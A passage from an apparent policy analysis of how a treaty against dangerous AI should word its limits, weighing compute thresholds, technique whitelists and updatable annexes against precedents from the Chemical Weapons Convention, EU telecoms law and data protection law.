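All four proposals are meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, so this spread probably has little to do with different aims. The evidence doesn't yet show where danger begins, and the proposals use different safety margins. This weakens the claim that specifying a number prevents disputes, since much of the dispute would happen earlier, during the negotiations.

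Supporters of a numerical threshold can answer that governments should have this disagreement before signing, when they can see how far apart they are and compromise. If some proposed 10^24 and others 10^27, they could settle on the geometric mean, about 3 × 10^25, whereas nobody can calculate a midpoint between two readings of "unacceptable risk". The compromise would reflect bargaining power at least as much as danger, but the parties would know what they had agreed to.

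Proposals with the same ban on training can also set different limits on computing speed. Aguirre and Miotti et al. would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP, but Miotti et al. would cap computing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^20. A cluster running just within the lower limit would take about three years to reach the banned amount, while one just within the higher limit would take less than four months, giving other states far less time to notice.

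### Laws that expire with their technology

The legal theory behind technology-specific wording comes largely from domestic law. In "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws" (*Texas Law Review*, 2010), law professor Paul Ohm argues that a surveillance law limited to one technology stops being useful as people move to another. The government then has to return to Congress, which can study the new technology before deciding what to allow. Ohm calls this a technology sunset and prefers it to an expiry date because it comes when circumstances have changed.

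A technology-neutral law can expand to new technologies without a new decision by the legislature. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police could wiretap. The hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the law's wording was neutral. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband internet and internet telephone services, and a federal appeals court rejected challenges to the extension. As Ohm points out, the law then applied to services about which Congress had gathered little evidence.

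Drafters who choose neutral wording are in effect guessing that future inventions will deserve the same treatment as present ones. US copyright law, for example, covers copies made by any method "now known or later developed". Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenges this approach and proposes rules tailored to particular technologies, which an administrative agency would help update. A technology that fitted no category would come under a compulsory licence, a middle course between free use and a court order that could close the business. Linford (2016), in the reply *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, agrees with much of this analysis but attributes some of the faults to judges who did not apply the neutral approach faithfully.

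Ohm's argument is hard to apply to a treaty, because it depends on who loses when a law lapses. When a surveillance power lapses, the government loses a power it wants, so it has a reason to ask for a new law. When a new training method makes a compute ban ineffective, the states that use the method gain freedom. They have no reason to ask for a new ban, and they can refuse to accept an amendment.

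Ohm's argument also depends on technology-neutral background rules. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches whatever the technology, so some protection remains after a specific statute has lapsed. Ohm concedes that Congress could not enact technology-specific laws without such rules. International law has few equivalents for AI, and its usual starting point is that a state may do what no rule forbids.

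Even a national legislature may fail to reconsider a law in time. Section 702, a US law on the surveillance of foreigners, has an expiry date, and its last renewal ran until April 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal*, Congress then failed to reach an agreement, with some members of both parties demanding warrants and the Trump administration opposing any reform. The expiry was tied to a fixed date rather than to a change in technology, but an obsolete definition could lead to the same deadlock. Treaty conferences that decide by consensus are presumably even more prone to it.

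However, drafters can restore the incentive by naming the permitted technologies instead of the banned ones. Scher and colleagues do this with a whitelist. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only the techniques on the list, so a developer must seek approval for a new method, which stays forbidden unless the parties agree. The states that want the change then have to present the new technology to the others. Ohm's argument still holds under a whitelist, but the approach has a considerable drawback. The United States and China could each veto an addition, and approval of a harmless technique might take years. A treaty closer to Greenberg's compulsory licence would allow new methods under monitoring until the parties had classified them.

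### A narrow ban on one weapon

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer these weapons, but its wording is narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and it protects only unenhanced vision, which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

Naming lasers made the ban manageable because states could give up one cruel weapon without reconsidering the rest of their arsenals. A technology-neutral ban on weapons that cause blindness might have affected much of every army's equipment, since shell fragments and bullets can blind people too. The protocol also covers only laser weapons designed to blind, so armies can keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs.

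Wording alone may not explain why states agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 but remain deadlocked over autonomous weapons, which the experts' draft describes by function. Armies did not depend on blinding lasers in 1995, whereas several military powers now want autonomous weapons. Large training runs resemble autonomous weapons in this respect, since companies and governments have already invested heavily in them.

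The protocol also requires less of states than a training ban would. Scher and colleagues note that its language is not meant to stop everyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. A laser in a laboratory blinds nobody outside it, so a ban on use may be enough. But if a superintelligent system could escape control as soon as it existed, a treaty would have to forbid its creation, and governments would have to supervise research and industry in peacetime.

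### When developers turn to other techniques

The incentive argument for neutral wording is that a ban on one technique encourages work on others. Heim and Koessler reply in part that developers cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capability. Better algorithms do reduce the compute required, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion of the rule. That distinction helps in judging whether a company has cheated, but it matters less to a state worried about the resulting model.

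Scher and colleagues are more concerned that an agreement covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent kinds of AI that fall outside the definition. Their draft therefore defines AI without naming a method, as any computer system whose tasks involve thinking, planning or learning, or acting in the physical world, among people or online. They took the wording from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and they admit that it may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers. Their definition of a training run is also fairly open, covering the gradient-based methods used today and "other search/learning methods".

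The treaty's broad definition covers new techniques, and its thresholds exempt spellcheckers from most duties. But a technique can be covered and still not trigger any duty. If someone found a way to build dangerous AI with 10^21 FLOP, they could do so without reporting the run, getting approval or using a declared facility.

For this reason the draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute needed to develop it. These restrictions can apply to any approach to AI, including imitation of the brain, but they bring back the disputes over wording that the numbers were meant to prevent. Researchers would have to ask an international office whether a better training algorithm was a material advance. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach which needed few AI chips would probably require changes to the agreement and make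 enforcement much harder. Until the parties made those changes, they would have to rely on the research restrictions and the draft's general ban on superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test whether a system met that definition.

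## The case for a neutral duty with an updatable annex

The main argument for putting both a neutral definition and a specific figure in one treaty is that they have opposite weaknesses. Inspectors cannot test the definition, and new methods can overtake the figure. The main text states the purpose in neutral words, and an annex holds the figures, which a technical body can change without reopening the rest of the treaty. The general duty still applies when a figure is out of date, and inspectors can still use the figures while governments argue about the duty.

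Drafters who combine a neutral duty with an updatable annex still have to decide what legal effect the figure in the annex has and who may change it. Both decisions reopen the disagreements over neutral and specific wording, even though the combination is attractive partly because it seems to spare drafters that choice.

### What the figure does

In the annex version of the mass-harm treaty, a training run above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of unacceptable risk, which the government concerned can rebut. Drafters could instead make the figure a minimum, so that the treaty bans everything above it and the general duty covers the rest:

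> A training run breaches this Article if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP or if the resulting system poses an unacceptable risk of mass harm.

Or the figure could be a trigger for inspection and nothing more:

> Each Party shall declare any training run of more than 10^25 FLOP before it begins, and shall admit inspectors.

The two hypothetical models from the earlier comparison show what changes.

| Use of the figure | Pathogen model (10^24 FLOP) | Weather model (3 × 10^25 FLOP) |
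|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Unlawful if the accuser proves the danger | Lawful if its government proves it harmless |
| Minimum | Unlawful if the accuser proves the danger | Unlawful |
| Inspection trigger | Unlawful if the accuser proves the danger | Inspectors visit; lawful unless the accuser proves a danger |

The pathogen model's position is the same in every row. Its training run was too small to declare, so the accusing state may not know the model exists. Drafters who want the general duty to have an effect below the threshold therefore need to give inspectors access that doesn't depend on the threshold.

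The rows differ in how much harm a badly placed figure does. If runs of 10^25 FLOP become routine and mostly harmless, a minimum outlaws a great deal of useful work, and under a presumption governments have to prove one model after another harmless. An inspection trigger wastes inspectors' time, the least harmful of these mistakes. But it also achieves the least, because an inspector who finds a worrying model can only report it, and the parties must still argue over whether it is "unacceptable".

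The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses its figures in all these ways. Its highest threshold is a minimum, and its lowest triggers reporting and inspection. If developers exceed the limits without authorisation, the parties are to presume that those developers aim to create superintelligence. An accuser therefore does not have to prove what the developers intended, and the draft has no provision for rebutting the presumption.

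### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The main precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

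The drafters therefore listed permitted purposes instead of forbidden chemicals: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. Chemists make new compounds all the time, but people's reasons for keeping poisons change slowly, so a list of purposes needs updating less often. The quantity test helps inspectors judge purpose when they cannot observe intent directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly hold a few grams of a nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

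An annex names chemicals in three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic agents that states have developed or used as weapons, together with the ingredients for the last stage of making them. The schedules determine which laboratories and factories a government has to declare and which of them inspectors routinely visit. The ban also covers unscheduled chemicals. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that any chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon, even if it is on no schedule. Chlorine, for example, is unscheduled because industry uses it in huge quantities, but a chlorine bomb is still illegal.

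The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly serve to trigger inspections. Schedule 1 also limits stocks, so that a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes.

### Novichok and the simplified procedure

The arrangement's hardest test was the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed. Rumours and conflicting chemical formulas had circulated for years when the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011. The advisers found nothing they could verify, and the schedules stayed the same (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

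On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. The general ban still covered it, so Britain could go to the OPCW within days and accuse Russia of involvement in chemical weapons use. Russia denied involvement. A second poisoning with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, was fatal.

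Updating the schedules took much longer. At OPCW meetings in April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing them, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change. But under the Convention only a member state can propose a change, and none did until October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed one.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the schedules can be changed through a simplified procedure that needs no ratification. To amend the Convention's main text, a majority of all parties must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The table lists the simplified procedure's time limits alongside the dates of the joint proposal.

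| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A state submits a proposal | none | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days | mid-December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from submission | 14 January 2019 |
| Any state may object | 90 days from the recommendation | 9 April 2019 (Russia) |
| The Conference of all parties decides | its next session | 27 November 2019 |
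| The change takes effect for every party | normally 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 |

The process took 600 days, but without the Russian objection it would have taken about 360 (90 + 90 + 180). Russia had meanwhile submitted its own package, which the Council rejected in February 2019 because one group of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that group, and the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the modified Russian one together, the first change to the schedules in 23 years. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records talks between Russia and the three sponsors before the decision.

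In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found another Novichok-type nerve agent, which combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither.

The joint proposal described two families of molecules by their general structure, with four parts that could vary. Kelle puts the number of possible members at about 3 × 10^11, excluding those with ring-shaped parts. Russia's version of the same two families had seven members. Critics complained that the joint proposal included substances of low toxicity and might still miss dangerous ones, much as the compute ban includes the weather model and misses the pathogen model. Kelle takes the Navalny case to show that no list will ever be complete.

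The general ban applied to both poisonings without amendment, which is about as good a precedent for durability as treaty law offers. But it did not establish who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address their questions. The Convention also allows a challenge inspection of any site at short notice, but the questioning states seem to have decided not to request one.

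The Convention's ban depends on what the holder of a chemical intends. A similar test would suit a treaty against people who build AI to do harm, but it suits the risk ban less well, because a developer may create a dangerous general-purpose model with no harmful purpose. The Convention's quantity test is easier to adapt for AI. Inspectors could ask whether a project's compute and training data fit its declared purpose, and a weather model trained on decades of weather records would pass.

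Speed is the other difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Over 600 days that comes to

3^(600/365) ≈ 6.1,

so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 just to cover the same capabilities as on the day of the proposal.

### Changing a threshold overnight

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much faster updates. A technical body maintains the figures and definitions. If waiting would pose a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change a compute threshold, the size at which owners must declare a chip cluster, or the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

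For less urgent changes, the technical body makes a proposal, which either Council member can veto. The body can also require tests of models that developers train within the limits. If these models prove more capable than expected, it has grounds to lower the thresholds.

Other states may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them, and an amendment to the main articles takes effect as soon as the Council members agree. Washington and Beijing can therefore change the main text together, though neither can do so alone. A country that dislikes the result can withdraw. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer governments can respond faster. That is surely true, but India or France might see joining as agreeing in advance to whatever amendments the Council adopts.

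Scher and colleagues keep the figures in the main text of their draft so that readers can see them. They expect that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Under that treaty, each country settles inspection details with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### A list of permitted techniques

The technical body also maintains the draft's whitelist of training techniques. American and Chinese inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. An unlisted method would also be a clue that somebody had been doing prohibited research.

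The whitelist bans any unlisted technique in large runs, so it ages differently from a list of banned techniques. Suppose the parties quarrel and neither list changes for five years. If the treaty bans only named techniques, developers can freely use everything they invent in that time, and the list applies to less and less of what they do. Under the whitelist, they must use five-year-old methods in every large run. The treaty still works, but it also blocks beneficial inventions, including training methods that make models safer.

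A whitelist reveals less than a list of banned techniques, because to ban a dangerous technique by name, the parties have to describe it, which shows others what to try. According to Kelle, states often raised a similar worry about proliferation during the Novichok debates.

The whitelist can still become too permissive if its entries are broad. An entry such as "reinforcement learning", which means training a model by rewarding good results, would admit many methods that nobody has thought of yet. Narrow entries would require developers to get the technical body's approval for every small adjustment. The draft partly addresses this by letting the body approve a set of minor changes before a run begins. The whitelist does not apply to techniques that need too little compute for a run to require approval. For these, the draft relies on its research restrictions and the power to lower the thresholds.

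### When to write the figures and who can reopen them

Governments could sign the neutral text first and leave the figures for later. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine one form of this idea, the framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and adds detail through later agreements called protocols. They consider it perhaps the most workable approach to AI but warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They therefore recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope but also includes, from the start, specific obligations and means of implementation on issues where states already converge.

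States are unlikely to agree soon on a threshold for banning training runs, because the published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. They might agree sooner on a duty to report large runs, since a mistake in that threshold would do less harm. The annex should contain something specific from the start, because parties that sign with an empty annex may never fill it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, as its schedules of chemicals were part of the treaty from the first day.

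*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which covers national regulation of the most advanced AI, puts more weight on general principles. It recommends that regulators start with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and probably move towards specific rules as they learn what works. It argues that rules written too early go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The argument is convincing for a country with a capable regulator. But a treaty between rivals would need someone to do the supervising, and a government that does not yet trust the others may want a specific figure because it cannot watch them closely.

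Even a full annex may become outdated if nobody has both the power and the wish to reopen it. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) assessed eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria for adaptability. The laws contained many review clauses, but in all eight only the European Commission could start a revision, and six let it treat reviews as optional through phrases such as "where appropriate". Like supporters of an annex, Schrepel would keep principles in the main law and put compute limits in instruments that are easier to change. He also proposes "plural triggers", which would let several kinds of body, such as national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups, each start a review once some measure passed a preset level.

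The Novichok case supports letting more than one kind of body open a review. The OPCW's scientific advisers could recommend a change to the schedules, but only a state could propose one, and the first proposal came seven months after the Salisbury poisoning. Letting a technical body or a group of small states open a review would have saved some of that time. It would not have affected the Russian objection, which caused a longer delay. Plural triggers help when nobody has proposed a revision, but not when a powerful party opposes it.

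### Vetoes, experts and the pull of the list

In the draft treaty, a single Council member can block a change, and this veto is most dangerous in the situation for which the emergency power exists. If Chinese developers found a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could use that power to cut the threshold to a tenth, but if China withheld its approval, the old figure would return after thirty days. The United States could block a cut in the same way after an American discovery.

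The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state such a veto over its schedules. If a state objects to a proposal, the Conference decides on it, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Russia could delay the joint proposal but could not be sure of stopping it, which may help explain why it settled for a package. It's hard to imagine the United States or China letting a two-thirds vote decide how much AI it may train.

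Drafters could instead reverse the default, so that an emergency change stays in force unless every Council member agrees to cancel it. World Trade Organization members similarly adopt a panel's ruling on a dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Or the annex could schedule the reductions in advance, for instance by cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level each year until the parties agree otherwise. A veto would then leave the threshold falling on schedule instead of fixed. Either rule would make governments less willing to sign the treaty, because each would give up control over changes it cannot foresee.

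One objection is that an updatable annex gives political power to technicians. If a Director-General lowers a threshold, a company's lawful project may become illegal the next day. National law also may not change automatically to match the annex. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, as enforceable American law, partly because it doubted whether Congress may delegate lawmaking to an international body.

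The simplified procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention covers "matters of an administrative or technical nature", and toxicity fits that description fairly well. An AI threshold is less technical. Tests can show what models of a certain size can do, but somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable in return for medical or economic benefits. The main text should settle that judgement and leave only its application to the experts. It might say, for example, that the threshold must be below the smallest run known to have produced a model that can guide a novice to a pathogen. Officials applying a published test like this would have much less discretion than if they picked the number themselves. The Convention's schedules have criteria of this sort, and the Director-General relied on them in finding fault with part of Russia's package.

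A subtler danger is that parties come to treat the annex as the whole duty. A developer who stops a run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP will say that it has complied, and its government may agree. Kelle describes a similar tendency in chemical control, where many of the officials who implement the Convention are not chemists and find a list of names far easier to use than a judgement about purpose. He recommends that the parties reaffirm the general ban and make clear that it applies beyond war between states.

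They had not forgotten it, as the questions to Russia about an unlisted chemical show. But the routine work of declarations and inspections followed the list. An AI treaty could state that compliance with the annex does not prove compliance with the main duty. That would settle the legal point, but inspectors would still spend most of their time on whatever the annex required them to count.

A neutral duty with an annex is therefore less vulnerable to new techniques than a figure alone, and easier to inspect than a neutral duty alone, provided that the parties can agree on changes to the annex. Whether it is the best choice depends on which wording lasts, which wording inspectors can check, and who settles what the wording means. Supporters of the other two approaches also disagree with each other on these questions.

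## How long neutral wording lasted in telecoms and data protection law

European telecoms and data protection law have used technology-neutral wording for longer than most fields, so they are good evidence on whether such wording lasts. Some of their definitions are older than messaging apps and the mobile internet. Telecoms law also contains an early technology-specific rule for comparison.

### A radio band for one standard

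In the mid-1980s European countries ran different mobile phone systems on different frequencies, which made it hard to use one phone across the continent. Governments wanted a single digital system. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve part of the radio band around 900 megahertz exclusively for that system by January 1991, and to plan for it to take over the rest of the band.

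The directive never mentions GSM, the standard that engineers developed for the system. It describes a public cellular service provided to "a common specification", with digital voice signals and access for users from other member states. Lawmakers took this specification to be GSM, although the wording, read literally, might also fit UMTS, the third-generation standard that brought faster mobile internet to Europe from about 2003. GSM kept its exclusive right to the band for 22 years, until the European Union's *Directive 2009/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) ended it.

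The wait was a disadvantage because signals at 900 megahertz travel further than those at higher frequencies, which makes the band useful for reaching rural areas. But the reservation had also served its purpose. If each country had let operators choose any system for the band, a phone from Lisbon would have been less likely to work in Copenhagen. Specific wording makes sense when the aim is to get everyone to use the same technology. A treaty against dangerous AI has no such aim, except perhaps in measurement, where it helps if all inspectors count compute the same way.

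The text as amended in 2009 combines specific and neutral wording. It names GSM and UMTS, lists the numbers of their technical standards, and then admits any other land-based system that can coexist with GSM. The technical conditions are in a separate instrument, *Commission Decision 2009/766/EC* (2009), which the European Commission could change without new legislation. It first did so in 2011, about 18 months later, to admit fourth-generation systems. This arrangement resembles a treaty with an updatable annex, and it adapted much faster than the original directive.

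Opening the band to UMTS also put operators without frequencies there at risk of higher costs than rivals who had them, so member states had to check for unfair competition. Moving a compute threshold would likewise put some developers at a disadvantage, and they would ask their governments to oppose the change.

### A definition that held and one that failed

By 2002, EU lawmakers wanted one set of rules for all communications networks. *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), known as the Framework Directive, required national regulators to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of technologically neutral regulation. Two of its definitions look equally neutral.

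In short, an electronic communications network was any system that transmits signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means, whatever information they carry. The definition includes satellite, mobile and cable television networks among its examples. Meyers and colleagues observe that it has accommodated many technologies as they arose. When lawmakers replaced the directive in 2018, they kept the definition almost unchanged. One addition makes clear that a network needs no permanent infrastructure or central administration, so the definition covers groups of vehicles or devices that connect directly by radio.

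An electronic communications service was a service, normally provided for payment, "which consists wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on such networks. This definition names no technique either, but it suited an industry in which a phone company owned the wires and sold calls over them, so conveying signals and helping people communicate were the same business. Once people bought internet access from one company and got their calls or email from another, someone had to decide which of the two was conveying the signals. The answer mattered because providers of these services had to register with the regulator and follow telecoms rules.

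The problem was foreseeable, because Hotmail had offered email through a web browser since 1996. The directive's preamble mentions "electronic mail conveyance services" as covered, though its drafters may have been thinking of the mailbox that came with an internet subscription.

### SkypeOut and Gmail

Skype appeared in 2003. Calls between its users were free, and a paid feature called SkypeOut let them call ordinary phone numbers. In May 2011 the Belgian regulator asked Skype to register. Skype replied that it transmitted no signals itself. In 2016 the regulator fined it €223,454. Skype appealed to a court in Brussels, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the definition.

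In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the CJEU ruled against Skype, holding that a provider need not own the infrastructure if it is responsible to its customers for the transmission. Skype had contracts with phone companies and paid them to complete the calls, and SkypeOut could not have worked without those contracts. A clause in which Skype disclaimed responsibility for transmission made no difference, because otherwise any provider could escape the law by adding one.

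Meyers and colleagues write that internet call services such as Skype fell outside the definition, but the Court ruled that SkypeOut fell within it. They rely on a paragraph of the judgment about Skype's other features, such as instant messaging and screen sharing, which were not in dispute. (It's unclear whether that paragraph also applies to free calls between Skype users.) The paper is still right that the definition hid an assumption about how the industry works, though the Gmail case is better evidence for this.

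The German regulator ordered Google to register Gmail in July 2012. A court in Cologne agreed with the regulator, reasoning that users of an email service care about being able to communicate. But eight days after the SkypeOut judgment, the same panel of CJEU judges reached the opposite conclusion in *Google LLC v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019). Google did convey signals, because its servers sent emails onto the open internet as packets of data and received others from it, but the service did not consist wholly or mainly of conveying signals. Internet access providers and network operators did most of the conveying and were responsible for it. The dispute ended in a German court in February 2020, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2020).

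The cases differed because Skype had bought transmission from phone companies, whereas Google sent its packets over the open internet without such contracts. Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* describes this as the difference between reselling transmission and merely starting it, and notes that the status of messaging apps remained undecided. The definition was therefore neutral between copper wire and radio but not between business arrangements.

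In October 2020, in a case about the retention of communications data, the CJEU wrote that webmail services do involve "wholly or mainly" the conveyance of signals. It cited its Gmail judgment in support, including the paragraph in which it had held that Gmail does not. The court had misstated its own ruling within sixteen months, so governments with opposing interests could hardly be expected to agree on what the words meant.

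### The repair of 2018

EU lawmakers had rewritten the definition before either judgment. In December 2018 they adopted the European Electronic Communications Code (*Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2018), which replaced the old rules two years later. They acknowledged in its preamble that the earlier measures reflected a sector in which the same companies ran the networks and sold the services. They also observed that users don't care whether a provider conveys the signals itself.

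The Code keeps services that consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals as one category and adds two more, internet access and the "interpersonal communications service". The latter lets a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. The table shows the effect of this change.

| Service | 2002 definition | 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Call between ordinary phones | Covered | Covered |
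| SkypeOut | Covered, by the 2019 ruling | Covered |
| Gmail | Not covered, by the 2019 ruling | Covered, with fewer duties |
| Messaging app | Unsettled | Covered, with fewer duties |

Lawmakers dropped the assumption that users pay with money at the same time. The old definition required a service "normally provided for remuneration", and Google had argued that Gmail was free to its users, a point the CJEU did not need to decide. Under the Code's preamble, handing over personal data or having to look at advertisements also counts as remuneration.

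The new wording also rests on assumptions. Services that connect to ordinary phone numbers have more duties than those that do not. This distinction is technology-specific and will matter less if people stop using phone numbers. An interpersonal service must also connect "persons". The preamble excludes exchanges between machines but includes some communications with companies if a human is on at least one side. A customer's conversation with a company's AI agent could therefore be either included or excluded.

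The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, used the telecoms definition of a service, so changing that definition also changed which services the directive covered. Bird & Bird's *UK & EU Data Protection Bulletin* (2019) pointed out that the Gmail ruling left such services outside the ePrivacy rules until the Code took effect. When it did, in December 2020, email and messaging companies came under the rules. Some had been voluntarily scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse and now lacked a clear legal basis for doing so. The EU had to pass a temporary exemption in July 2021. If an AI treaty refers to another body's definition instead of copying it, a change to that definition could also change the parties' obligations in ways they didn't expect.

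The Code also combines technology-specific and neutral wording in a way that AI drafters could copy. It defines a "very high capacity network" as one that uses optical fibre up to a point near the user, or any network that performs similarly under usual peak-time conditions. An AI treaty could cover systems trained with more than a given amount of compute, and any others that match the performance of a known model above that threshold on stated tests. Developers could still argue about the tests, but a more efficient training method would not by itself take a model outside the treaty.

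### A default rule in a trade treaty

Neutral wording has also worked between states, in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each member lists the services it opens to foreign companies. This raised the question of whether a promise to open voice telephony covered only calls over cables or also calls by radio and satellite.

In January 1997 the chairman of the telecoms negotiations proposed, in *Notes for Scheduling Basic Telecom Services Commitments*, that a telecoms service a country has opened may be provided "through any means of technology", such as cable, wireless or satellites, unless the country notes otherwise in its list. *Technological Neutrality* (Smith, 2017), a presentation published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, quotes an account that adds the internet to these examples. Countries did not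 have to amend anything to include it.

The note states that it has no binding legal status. The negotiating group adopted it and attached it to its report, and individual countries can also refer to it in their lists of commitments. Roy's *Telecommunications in Trade in Services* shows a sample list in which the country bases its telecoms commitments on the note. Because the lists are part of the treaty, such a reference gives the note considerably more legal weight.

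The note succeeded partly because its task was modest. It establishes that a listed service may be delivered over any technology, but not whether a new product counts as that service. WTO tribunals later had to decide that question for online gambling and digital music. The note also lets any country opt out of neutrality by writing in a restriction.

An AI treaty could borrow the default, so that its duties apply to systems built with any technique unless a party declares an exception. This would at least put the exceptions on record. But they would be riskier than in trade, where some foreign firms lose business if a country opens its phone market to cable but not satellite companies. A country that accepts limits on every kind of AI except one gives its developers a reason to work on that kind.

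### Forty-five years of "personal data"

Data protection law has the longest-lived neutral definition. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, on the automatic processing of personal data, opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in October 1985, when a typical data protection problem was a government or bank computer with records on thousands of people. The Convention defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. That wording doesn't depend on a particular technology, and the EU later adopted nearly the same definition.

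The Council of Europe's *Modernisation of Convention 108* concludes that the core principles have stood the test of time and calls the neutral approach "an undeniable strength". The Council was assessing its own treaty, though, and it still revised the text for two reasons, the challenge from new information and communication technologies and weak implementation. By then, the Convention had been the basis of data protection law in more than 40 European countries, according to the Council's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018).

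The 2018 revision replaced wording that had aged. The 1981 text refers to "automated data files" and to the "controller of the file", as though information stayed in a collection that one organisation kept. The revised text refers to data processing and to a controller, and adds rights for people affected by automated decisions. The definition of personal data lasted, but the drafters had built an assumption about record-keeping into the words around it, much as the telecoms drafters had done with "conveyance".

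Amending a treaty is also slow. The amending protocol opened for signature in October 2018, and seven years later it still lacked the ratifications to enter into force. EU lawmakers did not need every national parliament to ratify the Code, and their new telecoms definition was in force after two years.

The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, states that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used" (Recital 15). The stated purpose is to prevent circumvention. The three usual meanings of neutrality do not quite capture this concern, which matters a great deal for an AI ban.

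### The price of a durable definition

The definition has lasted partly because it leaves open whose knowledge counts in deciding whether a person is "identifiable". The same person can be identifiable to one organisation and not to another, and judges have spent years working out the answer.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to the federal government storing the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Many users receive a new one from time to time, and normally only their internet provider knows who had which address. In 2016 the CJEU ruled that such an address is personal data for a website operator if the operator has, and is reasonably likely to use, legal means of finding out who had it. German law appeared to offer such means, because after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could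 get the name from the provider. In a country without such a procedure, the same address might not be personal data.

The question came up again in *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the CJEU in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and several people complained that it had not told them. The Court held that the comments were personal data for the Board, which could match the codes to names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way of identifying the writers. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify the writers.

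The law can thus apply to a file in one office but not to the same file in another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this reading to the GDPR. The proposal came 44 years after Convention 108, and the parties to a weapons treaty could not wait that long for clarity about its central term. But a list of types of personal data written in 1981 would have included names and account numbers but not IP addresses, and courts would have had no basis for treating IP addresses as personal data.

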